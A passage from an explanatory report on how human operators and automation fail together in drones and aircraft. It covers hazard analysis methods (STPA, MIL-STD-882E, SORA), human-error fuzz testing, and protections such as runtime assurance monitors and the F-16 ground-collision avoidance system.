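Reuters, which obtained the videos, reports that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software controlling them. Its source is one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the events. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that in the published inquiries into Watchkeeper or the Tempe crash, where readers can check the sequence of events.

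Neither accident quite fits the pattern in which automation fails and a supervisor misses it. If a person sent the command to the towed vessel by mistake, the person failed first and the automation didn't catch the mistake. Blocking acceleration while the boat was under tow would have prevented the accident, regardless of who or what sent the command. In the collision, the first boat stalled, so the second boat had to detect an obstacle that should have been moving, or someone had to stop the second boat while colleagues were busy with the first. Obstacle detection and human intervention might each have worked on an ordinary run, but the stall tested both at the same moment.

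The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had acquired the technology for the tests. After the collision, it indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents.

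## Finding joint failures before the system is built

An engineer could have found the hazard in the Channel Islands Harbor towing accident on paper by asking when a command to speed up would be dangerous. One answer is when another boat is towing the one that receives the command. Safety engineers have methods for asking such questions systematically, so that finding the hazard doesn't depend on somebody happening to think of towing.

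### Broken parts and dangerous commands

The older methods concentrate on things that break. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail, and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combine the probabilities of those failures. Both methods suit pumps and wiring, which wear out at rates engineers can measure.

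Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that this approach assumes components behave the same way alone as they do together. They cite, for example, a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not trip, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and added engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit an embankment. A search for broken parts would miss the cause, because the software had followed its rule and the pilots had done what normally works.

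Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this one. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which a controller, human or automated, issues commands, receives feedback and acts on its own model of the situation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarizes the four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a single diagram of who commands what that includes both operators and software, find the situations in which each command would be unsafe, and work out how those situations could arise.

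A fault tree, an older method, can also include an operator's mistake, and even a cause shared by the operator and the software, if the analyst thinks of it. The advantage of STPA is that its procedure makes the analyst look for both.

### A wildfire drone, step by step

Fleming, Elks and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber-Physical Security Through Resiliency*, analyze a drone that photographs terrain to locate fires. The loss they consider is that the fire service sends its crews to the wrong place. The hazard is that the drone photographs one area while the fire service believes it is seeing another. The command to examine is "take a picture", and it can be unsafe in four ways:

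| Problem with the command | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Missing | The drone passes over waypoint A without taking a picture, and nobody sees the fire there |
| Given in the wrong situation | The drone photographs another area, and the fire service takes it for waypoint A |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The camera fires before the drone has reached waypoint A |
| Too long or too short | Recording stops before the camera has covered the whole area |

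Fleming and colleagues examine the case in which the camera fires out of order because position data is wrong or late, even though the drone is flying stably and the camera works. They were looking for openings for a cyberattack, so they trace the problem to the navigation equipment.

Invented details can extend the example to include the operator. Suppose the drone flies at 20 meters per second and its position data is 30 seconds old. The software then registers the drone as being at waypoint A when it is 600 meters away, takes the picture and labels it "waypoint A". In another version, the position data is correct, but an operator distracted by a radio call presses the camera button too early. The software labels the picture with the name of the waypoint the drone is flying towards.

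Each cause leads to a requirement:

- For the software: do not label a picture with a waypoint's name if the position data is more than two seconds old, which limits the error from delay to 40 meters.
- For the operator's mistake: label every picture with the place the camera was pointing at, and show that place on the map.

Blocking the camera until the drone arrives would also prevent the operator's mistake, but then nobody could photograph an unexpected fire on the way.

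A third requirement, that the operator confirm the location before sending the picture, would do little to catch old position data, because the operator's map uses the same data and would show the drone at waypoint A. Comparing the picture with a stored image of the terrain would provide a more independent check.

STPA can produce very long lists. A drone with 40 commands, each of which can go wrong in four ways in five phases of flight, gives 800 combinations to consider. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank them, using electric air taxis as its case study. The basic method also doesn't estimate probabilities. It can reveal that two failures are linked, but someone still has to measure whether the link matters in 5% of cases or 50%.

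Learned software is harder to analyze this way. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied the method to a neural network controller. An analyst can work out which of the network's commands would be dangerous, but the method's control diagram can't show which inputs would make the network issue them.

### Deciding who does what

Many joint failures begin when designers divide the work between people and software, a step called function allocation. Risser (2011) observes in *Human Resilience* that designers of rigid systems often expect the human to supply all the resilience, without saying so. The operator gets whatever the software can't do. The Defense Science Board recommended making the division explicit and allowing it to change between phases of a mission, since a drone may need different help during takeoff than on patrol.

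Mary Cummings offered a guide for this at the National Academies workshop. Her scale runs from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. People master basic skills first, which frees their attention for following rules, and so on up the scale. Tasks become harder to automate in the same order, especially when the situation is uncertain. Applied to a surveillance drone, the scale might give:

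| Task | Level | Who should do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding altitude in gusts | Skill | Software |
| Starting the lost-link procedure | Rule | Software, in most cases |
| Working out why the engine lost power | Knowledge | A person, with help from software |
| Choosing where to come down in a place nobody planned for | Expertise | A person |

Cummings's advice on skills applies only when the sensors are good. Landing is largely a skill, but the Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down crashed after its altimeters measured the distance to a cloud instead of the ground.

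The advice on expertise is more open to dispute. Cummings described an approach at Aurora Flight Sciences in which the robot does the dull work and a person steps in when uncertainty is greatest. The experiments on boredom and skill fade suggest that a person who has done little for hours will be least prepared at that point. By contrast, *MIL-STD-46855A*, a US military standard for human engineering, calls for enough decision support that people seldom have to decide under uncertainty, time pressure or heavy workload.

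These positions are compatible if a person handles an unfamiliar emergency badly but software handles it worse. Cummings reported a small experiment that fits this reading. Supervisory control helped drone operators in normal conditions and slowed them down in a simulated accident, but they did no worse than operators flying by hand. Removing the automation would not have helped them in the accident, though more time and better information might have.

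Cummings had also published the scale by 2014. AI now does expert work in fields such as mathematics and programming, so the need for expertise is no longer a reliable sign that a task needs a person. But a mathematician can check a proof before relying on it, while nobody can check an emergency landing in advance. A more durable rule would be to ask whether anyone can detect a wrong answer in time to correct it. If so, software can attempt even a difficult task; otherwise, designers need strong evidence that whoever does it, human or machine, is reliable.

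Risser proposes letting tasks move back and forth during a mission, but each handover adds work when the operator may already be busy. He recommends that the system explain why a task is moving, how urgent it is and how long the operator will have it.

### Designing for operators who vary

Human systems integration is the part of systems engineering that covers staffing, training, interfaces, workload and the safety of the people in a system. It is useful mainly because it makes engineers consider these together, since saving money on one often adds costs in another. A manufacturer that keeps a confusing console saves money on design, but the owner pays for longer training and more accidents. SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out how contractors on US defense programs should carry out this work from design to disposal, though each program can tailor the requirements.

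The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks remedies for a hazard from most to least effective. Applied to the matching levers in the Nogales crash, the ranking gives:

1. Eliminate the hazard, by never using the same lever for the fuel and the camera.
2. Change the design to make the mistake less likely or less harmful, for example by making the fuel cutoff position harder to reach.
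3. Add a device that interrupts the accident, such as a lock that prevents a transfer until the levers match.
4. Add a warning, such as a distinct alarm for a closed fuel valve.
5. Rely on procedures and training.

The crew at Nogales had a checklist, which is at the bottom of the list, and an alarm that sounded like every other alarm. The standard, published six years after the crash, advises against relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone.

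Robust parameter design goes further by measuring differences between operators. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed it for manufacturing. He separated the settings a designer can choose from the disturbances nobody can control in use, such as temperature. The designer tests each setting under each combination of disturbances and picks the one that works acceptably in all of them, even if another setting does better in favorable conditions.

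An operator's tiredness can be one of the disturbances. Suppose a designer is choosing how sensitive a drone's manual controls should be, and measures how many feet of height operators lose while stopping an unexpected descent. The numbers are invented:

| Sensitivity | Rested, calm air | Rested, gusts | Tired, calm air | Tired, gusts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 100 | 120 | 200 | 500 | 230 |
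| Low | 220 | 230 | 250 | 280 | 245 |

High sensitivity has the better average. It is also the setting that crashes a drone at 400 feet, when a tired operator overcorrects in gusts. Taguchi's measure for a result that should be as small as possible is

signal-to-noise ratio = −10 × log₁₀(average of y²)

where y is the height lost in each condition. Squaring gives large losses extra weight. The ratio is −49.0 for high sensitivity and −47.8 for low, and higher is better, so Taguchi's measure favors low sensitivity.

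The table also shows why the disturbances have to be tested together. With high sensitivity, gusts alone add 20 feet to the loss and tiredness alone adds 100. Someone who tested them separately would expect a loss of about 220 feet when both are present, which is less than half the true figure.

Differences among operators are harder to test than differences in temperature. Operators have to work a long shift to become tired, they improve with practice, and they vary so much that the designer needs several in every condition. A full comparison of eight designs under four combinations of disturbances, with ten operators, requires 320 sessions. Statisticians have also criticized Taguchi's ratio for combining the average and the variation into one number. A designer can avoid this by reporting the two separately, along with the worst case.

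### Testing mistakes and faults together

Ordinary test flights rarely reveal a joint failure, because a fault and the operator's mishandling of it must occur on the same flight. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000 and the operator mishandles it one time in 100. Testers would need about 300,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing the joint failure at least once. If they cause the fault deliberately on every flight, they need only about 300. However, a crew that expects a fault is more alert than a crew on an ordinary flight. A realistic test would hide the fault in a long, quiet session, so each trial would take much longer.

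Testers can inject human mistakes as well. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) took up the idea in *HIFuzz* after one of their search-and-rescue drones climbed to 734 feet in 2023, above the legal limit of 400. The operator had not set what the drone should do at the boundary of its permitted area, had left the throttle slightly above neutral, and reacted late when the drone flew off course. The researchers call it "very shortsighted" to blame the operator for such accidents.

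The researchers adapted fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many varied inputs to find failures. Their inputs were human actions, such as changing the flight mode, moving the throttle or stopping the motors, combined with different winds, boundary settings and stages of flight. There were about 160,524 combinations before they varied the exact timing.

The researchers ran 700 of these in simulation, with software playing the operator. They grouped the results and chose 29 tests to repeat with a person at a real controller, still flying a simulated drone. They judged 19 of the 29 to be problematic. In three tests, the operator pressed the switch that stops the motors. The drone landed immediately in one, as intended, and flew back to its launch point in another. In the third, the autopilot and the operator competed for control and the drone crashed.

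The tests also led to a better design. The flight controller required the throttle to be fully down before takeoff, but an operator taking over later needed it at neutral. Operators had to move it during takeoff, while supervising several drones, and often left it slightly off neutral. Chambers and colleagues reprogrammed the takeoff so that the throttle could start at neutral, which removed the task, whereas a reminder would have added to the workload that was causing the mistake.

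The researchers deliberately chose tests that looked interesting, so the 19 problems in 29 tests should not be read as a failure rate. An app also told the operator which mistake to make and when, so the method shows whether a drone can survive a mistake but not how often a tired operator would make it. And 700 tests cover less than 0.5% of the combinations. When the paper appeared, only one of the tests had been run in the field.

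Field tests are still necessary because simulators can miss faults. For months, the same system had a takeoff fault that appeared on about one in seven real takeoffs but never in the simulator. Ten real takeoffs would have had a 79% chance of revealing it.

AI advisers need different questions, because they can fail without anything visibly going wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes asking these questions during design. Analysts diagram the decisions of the person and the software side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and list how that exchange could fail. They then adapt the list to the job and trace the causes and effects of each failure. The questions include whether a slight change in input causes a large change in output, whether the output conveys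 uncertainty, and whether performance declines gradually near the limits of the conditions the system was designed for.

Their invented example is an AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. The controller might then ignore the AI, including on later occasions when it is right, or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues trace the problem to unfamiliar data and recommendations that keep changing. A rule that keeps a recommendation the same unless the situation changes substantially could help with the second cause, but might delay a necessary correction.

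They have not yet shown that analysts find more failures with the framework than without it. Its questions would still be a useful source of test cases for a method like HIFuzz, which can only test the mistakes and faults someone has listed.

### What the rules require

MIL-STD-882E comes close to requiring an analysis of joint failures. Its system hazard analysis task treats the human as a component of the system and covers human errors as well as dependent, simultaneous and common-cause failures. But a contractor has to do this analysis only if the contract names the task. The mandatory part of the standard requires a search for hazards that includes "human interfaces" and users' knowledge and abilities, without explicitly mentioning combined failures.

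Another part of the standard could make the problem worse. It sets the amount of software analysis partly by how much control the software has. If software acting alone could cause a death, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. The program can skip the code analysis if a "control entity", which can be a person, has to complete the command and there are redundant, independent safeguards. This is reasonable when the safeguards are independent. But if a designer counts an operator who sees only what the software displays as independent, the software gets less analysis because of a safeguard that may not work.

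The standard has changed little since 2012. The latest version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link its changes to a Pentagon plan for reducing harm to civilians. They also report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a full revision. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a defense webinar from DSIAC, warned that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to systems with AI. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) suggests borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, noting that the military one gives little detail on specific remedies. In May 2026, the Air Force (2026) added system and software safety guidance for one of its test centers, the Arnold Engineering Development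 Complex.

Many civil regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. A drone's owner scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the two scores determine one of six levels, with more evidence required at higher levels. The safety objectives include automatic protection against human error, safe recovery from it, and a human factors evaluation of the control station. JARUS released version 2.5 in 2024, and regulators in the UK and the EU adopted versions of it in 2025.

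SORA therefore addresses human error more directly than the mandatory part of the military standard does. But it sets separate objectives for human error and technical faults, and an owner can meet both without showing that the crew could handle a particular fault. At higher levels, owners must also test their emergency procedures. These tests do combine a crew with a fault, but only for the emergencies on the owner's list. The two lowest levels do not require automatic protection against human error or a means of recovering from it.

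### Do these methods reduce losses?

The best evidence for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) concerns its ability to find flaws. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which specialists from the FAA, NASA, and European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analyzed with standard methods. The organizers then compared both groups' results with problems that had appeared in service, which neither group had known about. The specialists using STPA had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, including flaws in how people and automation interact. Most of the specialists believed STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

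This is a stronger test than explaining an accident afterwards, because the teams did not know the answers. But Thomas helped write the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Many of the findings are also the judgments of participants, who may have been inclined to think well of a method they had just spent weeks learning.

Leveson and Thomas make larger claims in the handbook. They write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods did and more, and took much less time and money. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. In the experiment, 21 students analyzed a train door, a braking system and a collision avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirements than fault trees or failure modes analysis did, but the inexperienced analysts needed more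 time for it.

Finding more flaws should reduce losses if engineers fix them, but the reduction is hard to measure. Suppose one fleet loses ten aircraft per 100,000 flight hours and a similar fleet, designed with better methods, loses five. Each would have to fly about 470,000 hours for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fleets would also need similar missions, crews and weather. New drone models rarely stay unchanged for that long, so a direct test may never be practical.

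### Is it worth the trouble for cheap drones?

All of this analysis is excessive for a single $500 drone that is supposed to explode with nobody else nearby. Its owner can buy another one, and a manufacturer that spends a year on hazard analysis may deliver a drone the enemy has already learned to jam.

But buyers usually want many drones. Suppose an army buys 100,000 of these and spends $1 million on analyzing and testing the design with real operators. This adds $10, or 2%, to the price of each. If the work prevents failures on 2% of flights, it saves 2,000 drones and pays for itself in hardware alone.

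Failures are far more common than that. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the operator's skill. At an 80% failure rate, a unit needs five drones for each one that arrives. If a clearer display or simpler controls cut failures to 75%, it would need four, which at $500 per drone would save $500 per arrival and reduce the crew's time in danger. But jamming causes many of the failures, and a person steers most of these drones by hand, so the figures don't show how many failures involve automation and people together. That share may grow as manufacturers add software that steers the drone through its final approach.

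The harm from a failed mission also depends little on the price of the drone. If a cheap drone labels a picture with the wrong location, the fire service may send its crews to the wrong valley. Under MIL-STD-882E, this would be a mishap only if it led to injury or damage. The standard also classes the loss of equipment worth less than $100,000 as "negligible". A program could therefore meet the safety standard with a drone that fails on most of its missions, so the buyer needs a separate requirement for mission success.

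The objection is weakest when a failure could harm other people. In January 2025, a consumer drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing, grounding it while the fire was still burning. According to the US Justice Department, the pilot flew the drone more than 2.5 kilometers away and lost sight of it, and he agreed to pay at least $65,169 in restitution. His lawyer said that he had relied on the drone's geofencing, software meant to keep it out of restricted airspace, and that the software had failed. If so, the accident involved both a pilot's error and the failure of an automatic safeguard.

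Under the military standard, any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", whatever the drone costs, and even an unlikely one counts as a serious risk. An owner of cheap drones could therefore reasonably skip most of the analysis and examine only the few commands that could hurt someone. One is the command to return home after a lost link, which on an attack drone would bring a live warhead back to its own crew.

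## Protections that work when either the person or the automation fails

Hazard analysis helps engineers identify dangerous commands, but they still have to decide what the vehicle should do when an operator or a program gives one. Some protections work the same way whoever made the mistake. For example, a device that turns a drone away from a hillside does so whether the operator was distracted or the autopilot miscalculated.

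| Protection | What it senses | When it acts | What it does | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime assurance | Position, speed and the next command | Just before a simple backup could no longer keep the vehicle safe | Gives control to the backup | The sensors are right and the backup works |
| Margin alert | How much control movement is left | While some is left | Warns the operator or eases the demands on the vehicle | Someone has time to use the warning |
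| Fallback mode | A failing part | Once it detects the fault | Continues more slowly or with fewer functions | The remaining parts can carry the load |
| Diverse sensors | One quantity, measured in different ways | When the readings disagree | Rejects a reading or stops the maneuver | The sensors don't share a weakness |

### A simple controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each command from the main controller before the vehicle carries it out. If the command is dangerous, a simpler backup controller takes over. The best-known version, Simplex, was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. The main controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers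 can therefore replace the main controller without verifying the monitor again.

The switching rule is:

- If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after the requested command, carry out the command.
- Otherwise, use the backup's command.

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be long before anything looks wrong. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 meters per second towards a wall, and the backup's only action is to brake. The distance it needs is

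distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the drone needs 8 meters for the delay and 40 to stop, so the monitor must act at 48 meters. If it waited until the wall was 30 meters away, the drone would still hit it at about 13 meters per second.

The monitor's guarantee depends on how accurately it models the vehicle. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the drone needs 58 meters to stop. A monitor that still acted at 48 meters would let it hit the wall at about 9 meters per second. Engineers could always assume the weaker braking, but the monitor would then intervene earlier on calm days too, and an operator inspecting a bridge might switch it off.

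Engineers can work out all the recoverable states of a simple vehicle in advance, while for a complex one, the onboard computer can simulate the recovery repeatedly during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation adapts better to changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), proving safety during operation gives the main controller the most freedom but may miss deadlines on a small onboard computer.

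The backup also needs a safe place to take the vehicle, such as a circle clear of hills for a fixed-wing aircraft. The designer must then decide when the monitor should return control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the vehicle is safe, the main controller may repeat the dangerous command, and control can switch back and forth many times a second. Keeping the backup in charge until the danger has passed avoids this.

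Another approach is to alter a dangerous command just enough to make it safe, which is smoother but usually needs more computing. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) simulated a related method that limits commands so that the aircraft stays controllable. In an extreme maneuver, the aircraft went out of control without the limits. With them, it flew the maneuver but came close to 15 g, or 15 times the force of gravity, which would probably make a pilot pass out. An unmanned aircraft could fly at that load if its airframe were strong enough, but a protection against one danger may still permit another.

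### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that a monitor can take over when a person fails comes from a crewed fighter. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn at almost 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Two spoken warnings played in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, completing the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

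The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can protect an unconscious pilot, who could not respond to even a clear warning. It compares the path its recovery maneuver would take with a stored map of the terrain. If that path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control when the aircraft is clear.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought pilots would probably do so after a single false activation. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers had them dive at the ground from various angles and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then decided that an activation would not count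 as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the maneuver could work.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked its maneuver because it was the one they had learned to fly themselves. These pilots had tested the system extensively, so ordinary squadrons might have been more skeptical. But *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found after its first year that the system was generally well received and that pilots did not think an activation hurt their reputation.

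In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which the system is designed to prevent, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

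The count comes from Lockheed Martin, which sells the system, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. The company also doesn't say how many times the system activated unnecessarily, so we can't compare those activations with the saves. A comparison of ground collisions per flight hour before and after the system's introduction would be stronger evidence. The 2016 case is still strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground.

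The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. That figure doesn't cover every way of hitting the ground. By design, the system stays off during landing, at speeds too low for the aircraft to recover, and when equipment it depends on has failed. The last rule is necessary because a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. But the rule also means a navigation failure can mislead the pilot and remove the protection at the same time.

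### From fighters to drones

Much of this design suits unmanned aircraft even better. The monitor is on board, so it needs no data link and adds no satellite delay. It also doesn't need an operator's attention, which helps when one person supervises many vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental versions for small drones, and ASTM, a standards organization, has published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft.

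The 5 g pull-up often doesn't carry over. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ, the height it loses is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1))

where g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the number of g the aircraft pulls. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 145 meters and needs about three seconds. A drone flying at less than half that speed, but able to pull only 1.5 g, loses about 175 meters and needs almost nine seconds. Its monitor has to predict much further ahead, which leaves more room for errors in wind and terrain and makes unnecessary activations more likely. Turning away can help. The experimental versions for less agile aircraft consider three or more maneuvers, and one popular method waits until only one of them would still work.

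The 1.5-second limit doesn't carry over directly either, because it was based on the anxiety of people aboard the aircraft. A drone's owner might accept an earlier pull-up that ruins some video in return for fewer crashes, while a military crew flying low to avoid radar might not.

Ground-collision avoidance would have done little in the drone crashes described earlier. At Nogales, the engine had stopped, so the aircraft could not climb. At Boscombe Down, the Watchkeeper was landing, and Auto GCAS stays off during landing. Those aircraft needed the more specific checks already discussed. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs with a monitor at each level, from the control surfaces up to the mission plan. These cover more kinds of failure, but they need a way to resolve conflicts between monitors, such as when one commands a climb to clear a ridge and another commands a descent to avoid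 an aircraft.

### Monitors for software that learns

Runtime assurance is attractive for learned controllers because nobody can check a large neural network line by line. The US military is now putting such software into full-size fighters. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports flight tests of F-16s that AI can fly under human supervision. A ground-collision monitor could in principle work the same way with the AI as with a pilot, because it checks where the aircraft is going, regardless of why.

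It is hard to make the monitor strict enough to be safe without letting it take over most of the flying. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* reviews the options. Filters that adjust commands can make the controls jitter, and designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify. Simplex is simpler, but its switching rule is only as good as the engineers' description of the states from which the backup can recover. If they describe too few, the monitor interrupts a learned controller that was flying safely.

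A monitor of this kind also depends on accurate sensor data. If the drone's vision network has failed in the dark, as the person detectors did in *AegisBench*, the monitor may calculate that a path is safe when it runs through someone the network has not detected. The system therefore needs to check perception as well as commands, for example by comparing the camera with a radar. Switching to a backup won't help if the backup navigates with the same failed camera.

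### Noticing that the margin is shrinking

Runtime assurance acts at the last safe moment. An operator usually needs to know sooner, especially when an autopilot is hiding a fault by compensating for it. Amir Farjadian, Anuradha Annaswamy, David Woods and colleagues developed a way to measure this, based on what they call capacity for maneuver. In its simplest form, for one control surface, it is

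capacity left = 1 − |control movement used| / maximum movement

In the earlier icing example, the ailerons can move 20 degrees. When the autopilot is using 5 degrees to keep the wings level, 75% of the capacity is left. At 15 degrees, only 25% is left, although the aircraft is still flying straight.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two uses of this idea with people in a simulator. In the first, a fault suddenly made the aircraft slower to respond, and a sound told the person to take over from the autopilot. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried three alert times: as soon as the fault began, late, and when the remaining capacity started changing unusually fast. The table gives the average error in following the intended path, and how much that error rose in the ten seconds after the fault began.

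| Arrangement | Alert after fault | Path error | Rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot alone | None | 478 | |
| Immediate alert | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Alert based on capacity | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late alert | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

The capacity-based alert led to 27% less error than the autopilot alone, but it was no better overall than an immediate alert, since the six-point difference is well within the uncertainty. Its advantage was a smoother handover, which disappeared with a milder fault, though that test had only three participants. When a mathematical model of a pilot replaced the people in the harsher test, the error fell further, to 318, so simulations without real operators may make such schemes look better than they are.

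The autopilot in this test had fixed settings, so it could not adapt to the fault and was easy to outperform. It had the most control capacity left at the end because it did not use the controls enough to correct the path. Unused capacity is therefore good only if the aircraft is also performing its task.

In the second arrangement, the autopilot keeps flying and the person decides how much performance to give up to keep some capacity in reserve. When the autopilot asks for more than a chosen limit L, its command becomes

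new command = (requested command + μ × L) / (1 + μ)

where the person sets μ. Suppose the maximum is 20 degrees, the limit is 15 and the autopilot asks for 19, which would leave 5% of the capacity. Setting μ to 1 reduces the command to 17 degrees and leaves 15%. Setting it to 3 reduces the command to 16 degrees and leaves 20%. The autopilot also relaxes the path it is trying to follow, so the aircraft might climb more slowly than planned. This change of goals is a modest form of graceful extensibility.

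Ten participants from the first test used this arrangement on a simulated F-16 that lost most of its control power in two steps. They kept more capacity in reserve and followed the path better than three autopilots alone, two of which failed to respond properly to the second fault. But the experimenters had taught the participants suitable settings in advance, and the screen announced each fault with a sound and a color for its severity. The program also gave the autopilot a rough estimate of the damage, which the pilot is supposed to provide in this design. The test shows that a trained person's setting can improve an autopilot, but not that a surprised operator would work out the right one.

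The alert can also miss gradual failures. It reacts when capacity changes at an unusual rate, which suits a sudden failure, but in the icing example capacity falls by only 2.5% a minute. That is far less than the ordinary variation in the experiment, so the alert would never sound. A drone would need a second alert based on how much capacity is left.

### Getting worse gradually

A vehicle that keeps some of its abilities after a fault gives everyone more time to respond. *Resilient Design and Operation of Cyber Physical Systems* (Vachtsevanos, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposes software that lowers an unmanned vehicle's performance after a fault to make the failing part last longer. Suppose a drone's motor is overheating 20 km from home. At 20 meters per second, the motor would last ten minutes, enough for 12 km. If slowing to 12 meters per second made the motor last 40 minutes, the drone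 could fly almost 29 km and get home. Slowing down to get home depends on a good estimate of how long the motor will last. If the estimate is too optimistic, landing in the nearest field would have been better.

A backup can also work differently from the system it replaces. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) distinguishes two identical systems from two that meet the same need in different ways, the second of which may be less efficient but sturdier. The paper is about ships with no crew to improvise a repair. It also recommends judging such ships by how far their abilities fall after a disruption and how quickly they recover, as well as by how often disruptions occur.

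The dependence formula from nuclear engineering shows why a backup sensor of a different kind can protect better than a more reliable one of the same kind. Suppose an altimeter gives a false height on one flight in 1,000, and the same conditions cause an identical altimeter beside it to fail half the time. Both are then wrong on about one flight in 2,000. If the second is instead a different kind of sensor that fails ten times as often by itself, but is affected by the first one's failures only 1% of the time, both are wrong on about one flight in 50,000. The cloud at Boscombe Down caused false readings from both of the Watchkeeper's laser altimeters but not from its satellite navigation.

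When two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which is right. A third sensor can break the tie by majority vote, or the designer can choose an action that is safe whichever sensor is right, such as aborting a landing. Aborting is safe only if the aircraft can still climb.

Displays can make the decline visible to the operator. On the F-16, two arrows move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where Auto GCAS will act, and meet when it activates. The test pilots in Lyons and colleagues' study said the arrows helped them anticipate the activation. A drone's control station could similarly show how much aileron the autopilot has left, which would have revealed the icing long before the autopilot failed. But Lyons and colleagues caution that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, and the later field study found that the display might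 change how pilots fly.

### Robust yet fragile

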